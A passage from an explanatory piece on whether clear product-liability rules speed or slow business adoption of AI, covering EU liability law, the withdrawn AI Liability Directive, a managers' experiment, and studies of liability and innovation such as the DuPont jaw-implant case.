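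It might delay some consumer products, because their makers can expect to pay compensation more often. It could also speed up adoption by businesses that buy AI, since an injured customer will have a clearer claim against the supplier. But a business that substantially modifies an AI system can count as its maker and take on the same liability. A company that wants to adapt a general model for a risky use may need legal advice on whether its changes count as substantial.

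A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with claims against people and companies that use AI carelessly. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, with rules that would have helped claimants obtain evidence and link a company's fault to an AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims still depend on national law, so a company that uses the same AI agent in ten EU countries may face ten different sets of liability rules.

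### Whether clear liability speeds adoption

Some supporters of stronger liability law argue that it would speed up adoption. If companies knew in advance who pays for which harm, insurers could set prices and lawyers could finish contracts sooner. The paper on the managers' experiment similarly suggests that clearer rules for each industry could encourage companies that have not yet adopted AI to do so.

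Their experiment gives this view only limited support. Managers who read about their own industry's regulator did not significantly reduce their plans, unlike those who read about a general law. But the text for transport companies described a regulator that wanted to remove barriers to self-driving cars, so it was favorable as well as clear. No group read about clear liability, so the experiment could not compare it with unclear liability. A company that complains about unclear law might also dislike the law once it understands it.

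Older research on other products offers better evidence. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that US manufacturers with higher liability costs generally did more research, except where those costs were very high. Moderate liability can evidently encourage companies to make better products. The study does not show whether customers then adopt those products sooner.

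*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies a case in which liability spread to companies that had little control over the harm. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then restricted sales to implant makers, and patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected such suppliers from most of these suits. An AI lab whose model runs inside another company's medical software is in a similar position, and could forbid medical uses if it feared unlimited claims.

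A clear rule can still slow adoption if it puts the loss on someone who can't bear it. If the law plainly made the heating company responsible for everything its agent said, the company would have a clear reason not to deploy the agent. It would deploy sooner only if the supplier had to pay, or if the rule made insurers confident enough to sell it a policy.
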